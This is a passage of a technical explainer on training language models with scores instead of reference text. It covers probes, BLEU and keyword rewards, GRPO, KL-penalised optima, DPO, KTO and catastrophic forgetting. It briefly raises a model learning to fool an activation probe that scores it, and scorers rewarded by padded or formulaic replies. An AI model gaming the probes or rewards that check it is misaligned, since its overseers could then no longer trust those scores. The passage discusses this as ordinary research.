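The probes also identified good responses better than Gemma's own written ratings did. Prasad and colleagues had each method choose the best of 256 attempts to deal with a false claim, and the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than the attempts Gemma rated highest. Gemma's activations therefore held information about its mistakes that its written ratings did not convey.

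The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from its retractions and corrections, and the remaining 35 came from inserting these into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Most of the improvement therefore required the probes to keep running after training. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic error in its fact-checking would affect both the training and the test, although Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand.

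A model might learn to fool a probe that reads its activations, so Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the starting model during training.

A response can also be scored by the model's own confidence, which is the average log-probability it gives to the response's tokens. This needs no judge or labels, but Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* that maximising confidence favours the most probable token at every step, which makes writing formulaic. In the bakery table, the most probable response is the praise, so scoring by the starting model's confidence would reinforce the fault the developer wants to remove.

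Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by first fine-tuning a model on good writing and then giving extra credit to tokens that the fine-tuning had made more probable. On a test of long-form writing, the fine-tuned model scored 83.1. Training on plain confidence raised this to 84.5, and training on the corrected score raised it to 86.3.

### Using a reference without imitating it

A developer who has a reference response can also score the model's own complete responses against it, as Ranzato and colleagues did with small networks in 2015. Several groups have since tried this with modern language models.

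BLEU, as used here, rewards sequences of one to four words that a response shares with the reference, and penalises responses that are too short. Suppose the expert's reference contains "your plan counts only one month of rent". The false statement "your plan counts every month of rent" shares six of its seven words and four of its six adjacent word pairs with the reference. The true statement "you have left out eleven rent payments" shares one word and no pairs.

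Despite this weakness, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU, given five references per prompt from other language models, picked the users' favourite 74.2% of the time, almost as often as the reward models did. Reference quality mattered a great deal. With one reference from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than always picking the longer response. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in many ways.

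Jiang and colleagues were more selective about what they used from each reference. They had a language model list the key points that a good answer must cover and pick out short keywords for each, about 15% of the reference's text in all. To calculate the content score for a key point, they took the length of the longest sequence of keywords that the response and the reference share in the same order, and divided it by the larger of the two texts' keyword counts.

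If the reference's keywords are "rent", "month" and "loss", a response with "rent" and "loss" scores 2/3. One that repeats all three keywords three times scores 3/9, so padding lowers the score. When Jiang and colleagues simply counted the keywords present, the model wrote very long responses and its average test score was 17.8 instead of 31.1. The full reward averages the content score with the result of the Python checks on style.

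Both groups compared their scores with reference matching and with a reward model. The table gives averages over each group's own tests of how well models follow open-ended instructions, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B (Chang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B (Chang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B (Jiang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
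| None | 34.3 | 29.1 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Reference matching | 40.0 | 33.2 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Reference matching, ten times the data | – | – | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 32.2 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 31.6 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Judge with a rubric | – | – | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Keywords and style checks | – | – | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Scoring with BLEU beat reference matching on Qwen2.5-7B in the first study but lost to it on the same model in the second. The references may partly explain the difference. Humans wrote nearly half of those in the first study's pool, while GPT-4o-mini wrote all of those in the second, which may have made the second study's references easier or more useful to imitate. The studies also chose their training prompts differently.

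Keywords and style checks did best in both columns where they appear. Reference matching trailed them by only 0.6 and 1.3 points when it had ten times the data, though Jiang and colleagues call even that gap substantial.

Li and colleagues replaced word-matching with PrefBERT, a small trained scorer with 150 million parameters that takes the reference and the response together as input. It was trained on about 19,000 answers, each rated from 1 to 5 for quality relative to a reference. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several scores, and separately by reference matching on the same references. GPT-4 and four of the researchers rated the resulting models, and the researchers did not know which model had written each response.

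| Training | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | 194 |
| Reference matching | 14% | 13% | 146 |
| ROUGE | 41% | 42% | 182 |
| PrefBERT | 71% | 51% | 258 |
| Reward model | 72% | 32% | 710 |

The model trained on the reward model's score wrote 2.75 times as many words as the model trained on PrefBERT's. GPT-4 rated the two about equally, but people liked the long responses less than the untrained model's. People gave the PrefBERT-trained model a higher average rating than the untrained model on all three sets of prompts. One of the figures for PrefBERT must be wrong, because its overall rate of 51% is lower than its rate on each of the three sets.

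In this experiment, the model got worse when it was trained to imitate the references but improved when PrefBERT used them to score its responses. Li and colleagues partly blame the references, many of which were casual answers from Reddit, and they say that reference matching remains valuable with high-quality data. A mediocre reference does less harm when used for scoring, because a response may score well without sharing the reference's tone or vagueness.

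Other evidence shows that scoring a response against a reference differs from copying the reference. After BLEU training, Qwen2.5-7B opened 27.1% of its responses with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that training amplified a habit the model already had. Jiang and colleagues found that reference matching produced wording closer to the references than their own method did, but only on the training prompts, not on new ones.

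### Combining several scores

A developer usually cares about more than one quality. Suppose the bakery developer wants replies that explain the error and are courteous, and scores courtesy from 0 to 1. The simplest way to combine scores for the two qualities is a weighted sum. Another way is a gate, which gives the response its courtesy score if it explains the error and 0 if it doesn't.

| Response to the plan | Explains the error | Courtesy | Sum, weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Sum, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Gate |
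|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise that omits the error | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| The error explained plainly | 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| The error explained as a list | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| An insult that omits the error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The expert's reference | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

With the first set of weights, the praise scores higher than two of the three explanations because its score for courtesy makes up for the missing rent. A larger weight on the error corrects the order but still gives the praise some credit, while the gate gives it none.

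Gates have drawbacks. If a model never mentions the rent, all its responses score 0, so it can't learn from the scores which ones were closer. If the gated criterion is wrongly scored 0, the response also loses credit for everything else it did well.

Chen and colleagues give a correct final answer a large weight of 4.0, compared with 1.0 for an essential item and between 0.3 and 0.9 for each other item, and divide the total by the sum of the weights. They write that meeting part of the rubric therefore "cannot compensate for an incorrect final answer", but these weights don't guarantee that. Rubrics have 4.3 essential items on average, which together outweigh the final answer. A response that met every other item but had the wrong final answer would score between 0.65 and 0.77, though few such responses would meet every other item, since some items depend on the answer being right. Chen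 and colleagues also describe an optional gate, which generally keeps the score at 0.5 or below unless the final answer is correct.

The extra weight seems to have helped. Before this stage of training, the model scored 47.5 on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Training with the new score raised this to 50.8, compared with 48.7 for an earlier rubric method that had no separate term for the final answer. Training with the judge that gave single verdicts lowered it to 42.7. With the earlier rubric method, responses soon grew beyond 8,000 tokens as the model collected partial credit on many items.

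On an open-ended version of the test, Chen and colleagues report a larger rise, from 16.3 to 23.6. But another of their tables gives 24.6 for what appears to be the same starting model, which would mean there was no improvement.

Prasad and colleagues calculated the reward by multiplying the probe's score by a score for legibility and a score for staying on topic. A correction that failed badly on any of the three therefore received almost no reward, even without a strict cutoff.

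### Checking a scorer before training on it

A scorer should agree with people about the defect being corrected, and high overall agreement doesn't show that it does. Suppose flattery decides one comparison in twenty. A scorer that gets all of those wrong and 80% of the others right would still agree with people 76% of the time, about as often as the reward models that Chang and colleagues tested.

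People also judge more reliably when the question is narrow. When two of Chang's co-authors compared 120 pairs of responses for general quality, one rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the comparison model in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. They would probably have agreed more often on whether a reply mentions the rent. A second model is a poor substitute for people here because it may share the scorer's bias, as GPT-4's ratings of the 710-word responses suggest.

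The developer should count false ones and false zeros separately. Suppose a scorer passes 10% of the replies that omit the error (false ones) and fails 10% of those that explain it (false zeros). The starting model's proxy score would average 0.39, close to the true average of 0.36, but about one in six of the passing replies would omit the error.

The scorer also has to be tested on the model's own responses, under the conditions in which it will be used. Prasad and colleagues built a hallucination probe that, on prepared examples, scored a false claim above a supported one 94% of the time. On new text from the trained model, where another probe chose the claims and the hallucination probe flagged them using a fixed threshold, 85% of its flags were correct but it caught only 56% of the false claims. These figures measure different things, but the 94% alone would give little indication of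 how many false claims the probe would miss.

For the bakery, a developer might draw 200 replies from the starting model and ask people to mark each one. About 120 would be praise and 50 would be plain explanations, but only about two would resemble the expert's reference. The developer would learn how the scorer rates the replies the model usually gives now, but almost nothing about how it rates replies in the expert's style. If training made that style common, the developer would need to draw and mark a new sample.

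## How is a model trained on such a score, and where does it end up?

Once developers trust a scorer, they still have to use its scores to adjust the model's weights. Reference matching makes this easy, because a slight change to a weight slightly changes each token's probability, and the loss changes smoothly with it. A score of sampled text has no slope for training to follow, because a slight change to a weight usually leaves the sampled reply, and so its score, unchanged. Occasionally the change alters a sampled word, and the score may jump from 0 to 1.

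The probabilities of the responses do change smoothly, however, and the policy gradient introduced earlier relies on this:

∇E[D] = E[D(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)]

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why training uses the policy gradient. The direct gradient, Σ D(x, y) ∇π(y|x), has a term for every possible text, and sampling can't estimate it because it isn't an average over the model's responses. The policy gradient is such an average, so training can estimate it from a few scored responses. The scorer can be any program or judge, because training doesn't need to differentiate the scorer.

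In the bakery example, suppose each of the five responses has its own logit. The gradient for a response's logit is π(y) × (D(y) − E[D]), which is +0.160 for the plain explanation, +0.064 for the list, +0.006 for the expert's reference, −0.014 for the insult and −0.216 for the praise. The plain explanation and the expert's reference both score 1, but the gradient for the plain explanation is 25 times as large because the model writes it 25 times as often.

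### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Adding ten to all of a reward model's scores does not change how it ranks responses, but it would make this estimate very noisy. If praise scored 10 and explanations scored 11, training would push up the probability of every reply it sampled, and push only slightly harder for explanations. The result of a small batch would therefore depend mostly on which replies were sampled.

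The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every score. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b Σ ∇π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

Training now makes replies that score above the baseline more probable and replies that score below it less probable. A good baseline is close to the score the model usually gets on that prompt.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard method for language models, trains a second network to predict the score from the unfinished response. Shen and colleagues note that this network has to be about as large as the model, which roughly doubles memory and computation, and that its training becomes unstable when most scores are 0 or 1.

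*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no second network. GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. In that paper, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on school mathematics problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a harder set.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives each response an advantage:

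advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the bakery model samples one plain explanation and three copies of the praise. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The explanation's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and the advantage of each copy of the praise is −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The table shows the result of one update, again with a separate logit for each response. The update is much larger than developers would normally make.

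| Response to the plan | Before | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| Praise that omits the error | 0.600 | 0.421 |
| The error explained plainly | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| The error explained as a list | 0.100 | 0.108 |
| An insult that omits the error | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| The expert's reference | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Expected desirability | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The insult has become slightly more likely. It was not in the sample, so the update did not penalize it, and it gained a share of the probability that the praise lost. Later groups would correct this whenever they included the insult.

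Dividing by the standard deviation can make a trivial or accidental difference count as much as the difference between explaining the rent and omitting it. If a reward model gave the four replies 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58. The division also gives rare successes more weight. One good reply in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65, but if four of the eight are good, each has +1. A related method called RLOO subtracts the average of the other scores from each score and does not divide. In the bakery group, it would give the explanation +1 and each copy of the praise −0.33.

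If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response.

Generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates with the same batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated model. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. They also remove the benefit of moving this ratio beyond a set limit. With a limit of 20%, if a token's probability started at 0.30, the training objective doesn't improve further when it rises above 0.36 in a good response or falls below 0.24 in a bad one.

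### The same credit for every token

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so GRPO applies the response's advantage to each token. In the plain explanation, the tokens that mention the rent get an advantage of +1.73, and so do the greeting and the commas.

Some of this misplaced credit cancels. Suppose all four replies begin by thanking the user for sharing the plan. The opening gets +1.73 from the explanation and −0.58 from each of the three others, which adds up to zero, so training acts on the words after the replies diverge. Training on the expert's reference would instead make the shared opening more common, and could make the praise more common too.

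The cancellation is exact only if every token has the same weight. The original GRPO objective first averages over the tokens in each response, so a token in a long response counts for less. If the explanation has 200 tokens and each copy of the praise has 50, the praise lowers the probability of the opening four times as strongly as the explanation raises it. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight and the two effects cancel.

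Credit can also go to the wrong words after the replies diverge. If an explanation of the rent includes a false remark about ovens, that remark also gets +1.73. Training can separate the explanation from the remark only by sampling many replies, including some that mention the rent without the false remark.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* that scoring whole responses makes the gradient noisier and requires more samples. They trained a second model to score individual tokens so that the combined token scores reproduced preferences between whole responses. Adding up the token scores would have favoured long responses, so they also tried averages and other combinations.

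A follow-up paper compared training on token scores with training on whole-response scores, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, when trained on token scores and 36.6 when trained on whole-response scores. The difference was small on a second test, MT-Bench (7.93 against 7.76). GPT-4o judged the responses. The paper also proposes scoring short, meaningful segments of text, because single tokens can be too fine a unit. Finer scoring can evidently help, but a token or segment scorer is another proxy that can be wrong.

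### The best distribution under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty that developers often add, training maximises

E[D(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution. Writing both terms as one sum gives

−β Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / (π0(y|x) e^(D(x, y)/β))]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by e^(D/β) and dividing by whatever number Z makes the results add up to 1:

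π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x) e^(D(x, y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible model is π\*.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out the result when every score is 0 or 1. The probability of each good response is multiplied by e^(1/β), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 7.4. Before rescaling, the total for the good responses in the bakery table rises from 0.36 to 2.66 and the total for the bad ones stays at 0.64, so expected desirability is 2.66/3.30, or 0.81. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is 54.6 and expected desirability is 0.97.

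| Response to the plan | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β approaching 0 | Perfect reference matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise that omits the error | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| The error explained plainly | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The error explained as a list | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0 |
| An insult that omits the error | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| The expert's reference | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
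| Expected desirability | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| KL from the starting model (nats) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 4.61 |

The same β can lead to very different results. A model that explains the rent only 10% of the time at the start would reach 0.45 with β = 0.5, not 0.81. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the desired share of good responses, μ, and calculating β from it:

1/β = ln [μ / (1 − μ)] + ln [(1 − A) / A]

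Here A is the starting model's expected desirability. The bakery developer would need β = 0.36 to reach 0.90. The developer could estimate A from the 200 replies marked to check the scorer, since about 72 of them should mention the rent.

### Why the two end points are so far apart

As β approaches 0, the probabilities of the praise and the insult fall to 0, and the three explanations keep their original proportions of 25 to 10 to 1. The result is the starting model with its bad replies removed, so every user learns about the rent. It is −ln 0.36, or 1.02 nats, from the starting model. With perfect reference matching, every user also learns about the rent, but the expert's text gets all the probability and the model ends up 4.61 nats away.

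Dymetman proves that no model with perfect desirability can be closer to the starting model than the filtered distribution. Any other such model has to travel the same 1.02 nats plus its own KL divergence from that distribution. For the expert's text the extra distance is 3.58 nats, all of it spent on making the model write one particular good response instead of the others. Correcting the error doesn't require that. (Whether a shorter distance also means that a model forgets less is a question for experiments.)

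The difference appears long before training is complete. In the earlier favourable case, the probability of the expert's text rose from 0.01 to 0.10, and the probabilities of the other four responses shrank in proportion. Expected desirability reached 0.42, and the model moved 0.14 nats from its starting point. The penalised optimum with the same expected desirability is 0.007 nats from the starting model.

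The example favours scoring, though, because the expert's text is very unusual. If the developer had chosen the plain explanation as the reference, a model that matched it perfectly would have ended 1.39 nats from the starting model, not far above the minimum.

The result also depends on D giving all three explanations the same score. Under the gated courtesy score from the previous section, the plain explanation scores 0.30, the list 0.20 and the expert's text 0.90. The expert's text then gets 93% of the probability at β = 0.1 and all of it as β approaches 0. In that limit, the model ends up 4.61 nats from where it started, which is where reference matching would have put it.

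GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe this as linear differences in reward leading to exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they use to illustrate a weak penalty, a difference of 0.01 in score changes the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. A small and possibly meaningless difference in score can therefore determine which response the model gives almost every time.

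When the two responses have equal scores, the plain explanation stays 25 times as common as the expert's text, however small β becomes. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the scores of good responses that the starting model rarely writes, so that the optimal distribution gives every good response the same probability. With β = 0.25, the expert's text would need a score of about 1.80 to become as common as a plain explanation with a score of 1. A developer who wants varied replies may reasonably choose a distribution other than the filtered one, even if the filtered one is closest to the starting model.

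### The two directions of KL divergence

The value of a KL divergence depends on which of the two distributions it averages over. The penalised objective minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π\*), which averages over the responses the model writes. Reference matching minimises the forward KL, KL(q‖π), which averages over the references.

Let t be the filtered distribution, with 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03 on the three explanations, and consider two imperfect models.

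| Model | Reverse KL, KL(π‖t) | Forward KL, KL(t‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the plain explanation | 0.36 | Infinite |
| Follows t 99% of the time and gives praise 1% of the time | Infinite | 0.01 |

The reverse KL penalises a model only lightly for omitting good responses but heavily for writing something t would never write. The forward KL does the opposite. Researchers therefore call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering". *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses a family of measures between the two to trade accuracy against variety. In experiments for *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), training with a reverse-KL objective led to one style of solution, while training with a forward-KL objective led to several.

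These labels matter only when the model can't match t exactly, because if it can, both divergences are zero at the same point. GX-Chen and colleagues add that training on a reward with a forward KL penalty does not minimise the forward KL to a target. It leads to a different optimum, which may still omit good responses.

Reference matching ends up 4.61 nats away because it uses a single reference, not because of the direction of the KL. A developer who used the forward KL with references drawn from t would end up at the same 1.02 nats as with the penalised score.

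### Simpler methods and what they give up

Generating and scoring new responses throughout training takes a lot of compute. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, estimated that it could take weeks for models with 10 to 20 billion parameters. Several simpler methods also train on a score or a verdict.

**Filtering.** The developer draws replies from the starting model, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes on the rest with the ordinary token loss. From 1,000 replies to the bakery plan, the developer would keep about 250 plain explanations, 100 lists and 10 replies like the expert's. The kept replies are samples from t, so perfect training on them leads to t. Filtering is practical here because the developer needs fewer than three draws for each reply kept. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls sampling from a target distribution intractable, which is often true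 in other cases.

The first training step in filtering is the same as a policy-gradient step with scores of 0 and 1 and no baseline. Later steps differ because the policy gradient uses new replies from the updated model. Filtering also doesn't use the 640 bad replies, so nothing pushes the model away from what they have in common.

Badrinath and colleagues keep all the responses and weight each one's loss by an exponential function of how much better than expected it scored. If the weights were e^(D/β) with β = 0.5, each explanation would count 7.4 times as much as each copy of the praise, and perfect training would lead to the β = 0.5 column of the table above. But the praise still has a positive weight, so training still teaches the model to produce it.

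**Preference pairs.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, it starts by solving the formula for π\* for the score:

D(x, y) = β ln [π\*(y|x) / π0(y|x)] + β ln Z

Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, but it is the same for both responses and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

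P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

m = β ln [π(A|x) / π0(A|x)] − β ln [π(B|x) / π0(B|x)]

Training minimises −ln P over the pairs, without a separate reward model or new samples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that this method performed about as well as, or better than, existing methods, including those based on PPO.

Suppose a labeller prefers the plain explanation to the praise, and β is 0.5. The DPO loss starts at 0.69. It falls to about 0.57 if the explanation's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.35 and the praise's falls from 0.60 to 0.50. But it also falls to about 0.57 if the explanation's probability drops to 0.20 and the praise's drops to 0.29. The remaining 51% could then go to insults, because the DPO loss, like the reference-matching loss, has no direct term for responses outside its data.

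DPO also leads to π\* only if labellers choose each response as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. With scores of 1 and 0, the formula predicts they will choose the explanation over the praise 73% of the time. If they always choose the explanation, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and β no longer determines where training should stop.

A response can win a comparison without being good. Badrinath and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which the preferred reply to a request for swear words was a rant about human stupidity. They add that DPO can't directly use a measure such as reading level unless the preference pairs reflect it.

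**Single labelled responses.** Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. Let r be ln [π(y|x)/π0(y|x)] and let σ(z) stand for 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is

λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z0))] for a desirable response

λ_U σ(β(r − z0)) for an undesirable response

The reference point z0 is in effect the model's KL divergence from the starting model. According to *SLIME* (2026), training estimates this divergence by pairing prompts with responses that belong to other prompts. The loss falls as the probability of a desirable response rises relative to z0. The developer can use the weights λ_D and λ_U to compensate for having many more labels of one kind than the other.

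The bakery developer could use the 200 marked replies as they are, 72 desirable and 128 undesirable, with the method from *KTO* (2024). The paper reports that the method was competitive with DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it matched or exceeded DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. The method lacks DPO's direct comparison between two replies to the same prompt, and like DPO it normally learns from responses collected in advance.

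**Unlikelihood.** An older method lowers the probability of specified tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text deGeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their reference-matching model always chose the most probable next word, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each unwanted token c, they added the loss

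−log(1 − π(c|x, earlier tokens))

The loss is 2.30 when the token has a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 when it has a probability of 0.1. In the sequence-level version, the model wrote a continuation of a text. A program then found the repeated word sequences, and training made the tokens in them less probable. Half the updates used this loss, and half used the loss from the model's earlier training so that the model kept training on normal text.

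The method trains on the model's own words, as the policy gradient does, but it needs a rule to identify the tokens at fault. A program can easily find repetition, but no token in the bakery praise is at fault. The loss also doesn't indicate what the model should write instead.

### When training misses the optimum

The formula for π\* gives the optimal distribution, but training may not reach it. The figures of 0.81 and 0.97, the preserved proportions and the 1.02 nats all describe this exact optimum.

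Leaving out the penalty is enough to change where training ends up. Without it, every mixture of the three explanations has a perfect score, so the final mixture depends on the path training takes. In the bakery example, the plain explanation gets the largest push at the start, and as it becomes more common, it gets a still larger share of later pushes. If training follows the exact policy gradient in tiny steps, with one logit per response, by the time expected desirability reaches 0.99 the plain explanation has 96% of the probability, the list 3% and the expert's text 0.2%. The model now rarely gives the other two explanations, although D gave them full marks.

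Some recent methods omit the KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum*, for example, drops it to encourage exploration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average score pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified planning task, where variety kept declining without the penalty. The penalty preserved some of that variety but reduced accuracy on the training problems, and it could hold back a model that initially gave a valid step little probability.

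Even with the penalty, a model may be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman shows this with a tiny model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last.

The model can still produce valid sequences by repeating a single digit. At β = 0.2, the trained model gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The filtered distribution would have given about 49% to the six valid sequences that the model had almost stopped producing at both values of β.

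This is because a small β puts only a small penalty on moving away from the starting model. At β = 0.01, an increase of 0.05 in expected desirability offsets the penalty for moving another 5 nats away. If repeating one safe response is the easiest way to gain that 0.05, training will favour it.

Dymetman also gave the tiny model access to both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the optimum exactly. When trained from the starting model with a weak penalty, it still put nearly all its probability on one sequence. Training with a moderate penalty first and then a weaker one made the problem much smaller. A real language model has far more capacity than this toy, but it uses the same weights for every prompt, so developers can't assume that it will reach the optimum for each one.

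## Does the benefit come from the score or from the model's own responses?

If the bakery model improves after the developer replaces the expert's reference with a score, the improvement could come from the score or from the model now training on its own replies.

If the developer fine-tunes the model on all of its own replies, including the praise, without any score, the average gradient is E[∇log π(y|x)]. This is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Apart from random drift, the model still explains the rent 36% of the time. The improvement therefore has to come from the score, or from some other signal that separates good replies from bad ones.

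Using the model's own responses might still help preserve its other abilities. Training on a new task often makes a model worse at things it could already do, such as arithmetic. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and most experiments that separate the effect of the score from the effect of the text's source measure it.

### The same correctness check, different writers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reference matching with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. A model that has learned little usually forgets little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping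 older skills. For the language models, the older skills included common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the older skills barely changed with GRPO but fell with reference matching. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when they learned chemistry by reference matching.

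GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which reference matching doesn't train on. To test whether this explained the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. One was SimPO, a relative of DPO that leaves out the starting model's probabilities. Another, 1–0 Reinforce, amounts to fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled throughout training.

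| Method | Who writes the training answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model in training | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model in training | No | Low |
| Reference matching | GPT-4o | No | High |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |

The results depended mainly on where the answers came from, and using wrong answers had little effect. But all four methods relied on a correctness check, because Shenfeld and colleagues also discarded GPT-4o's wrong answers before using the rest as references. The experiment varied the source of the answers while keeping the same standard of correctness, so it can't show that the score is unimportant.

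*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on one of three targets, which were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). The researchers measured the gain in accuracy on the target and the average drop on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and two safety tests. For reference matching, they used answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had passed the check used as the reward.

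The table shows the change on the target task, followed by the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, without GRPO's comparison between responses to the same prompt.

| Model and target | Reference matching | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
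| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Reference matching taught instruction following better than either reward method, but it caused more forgetting. Models trained with REINFORCE usually learned less than those trained with GRPO and forgot almost as little, so the way training used the score mainly affected how much the model learned. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

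However, the model's own answers have to be collected during training, not just once beforehand. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on correct answers collected from it before training, which is the filtering method from the previous section, and this did not prevent forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned MMLU this way, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, two Qwen models were at least as accurate on the target task as with reference matching, with little or no forgetting.

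A likely reason is that training on a score stops changing the model once every reply passes the check, because the average gradient is then zero. Training on a fixed set of replies keeps changing the model until it reproduces those texts, even if the model wrote them.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues explain forgetting by how far a model moves from its starting point. They measured this distance on the new task's prompts as KL(π0‖π), which averages over the starting model's responses. The distances in the previous section's tables average over the new model's responses instead. Across their language models, a curve based on KL(π0‖π) alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

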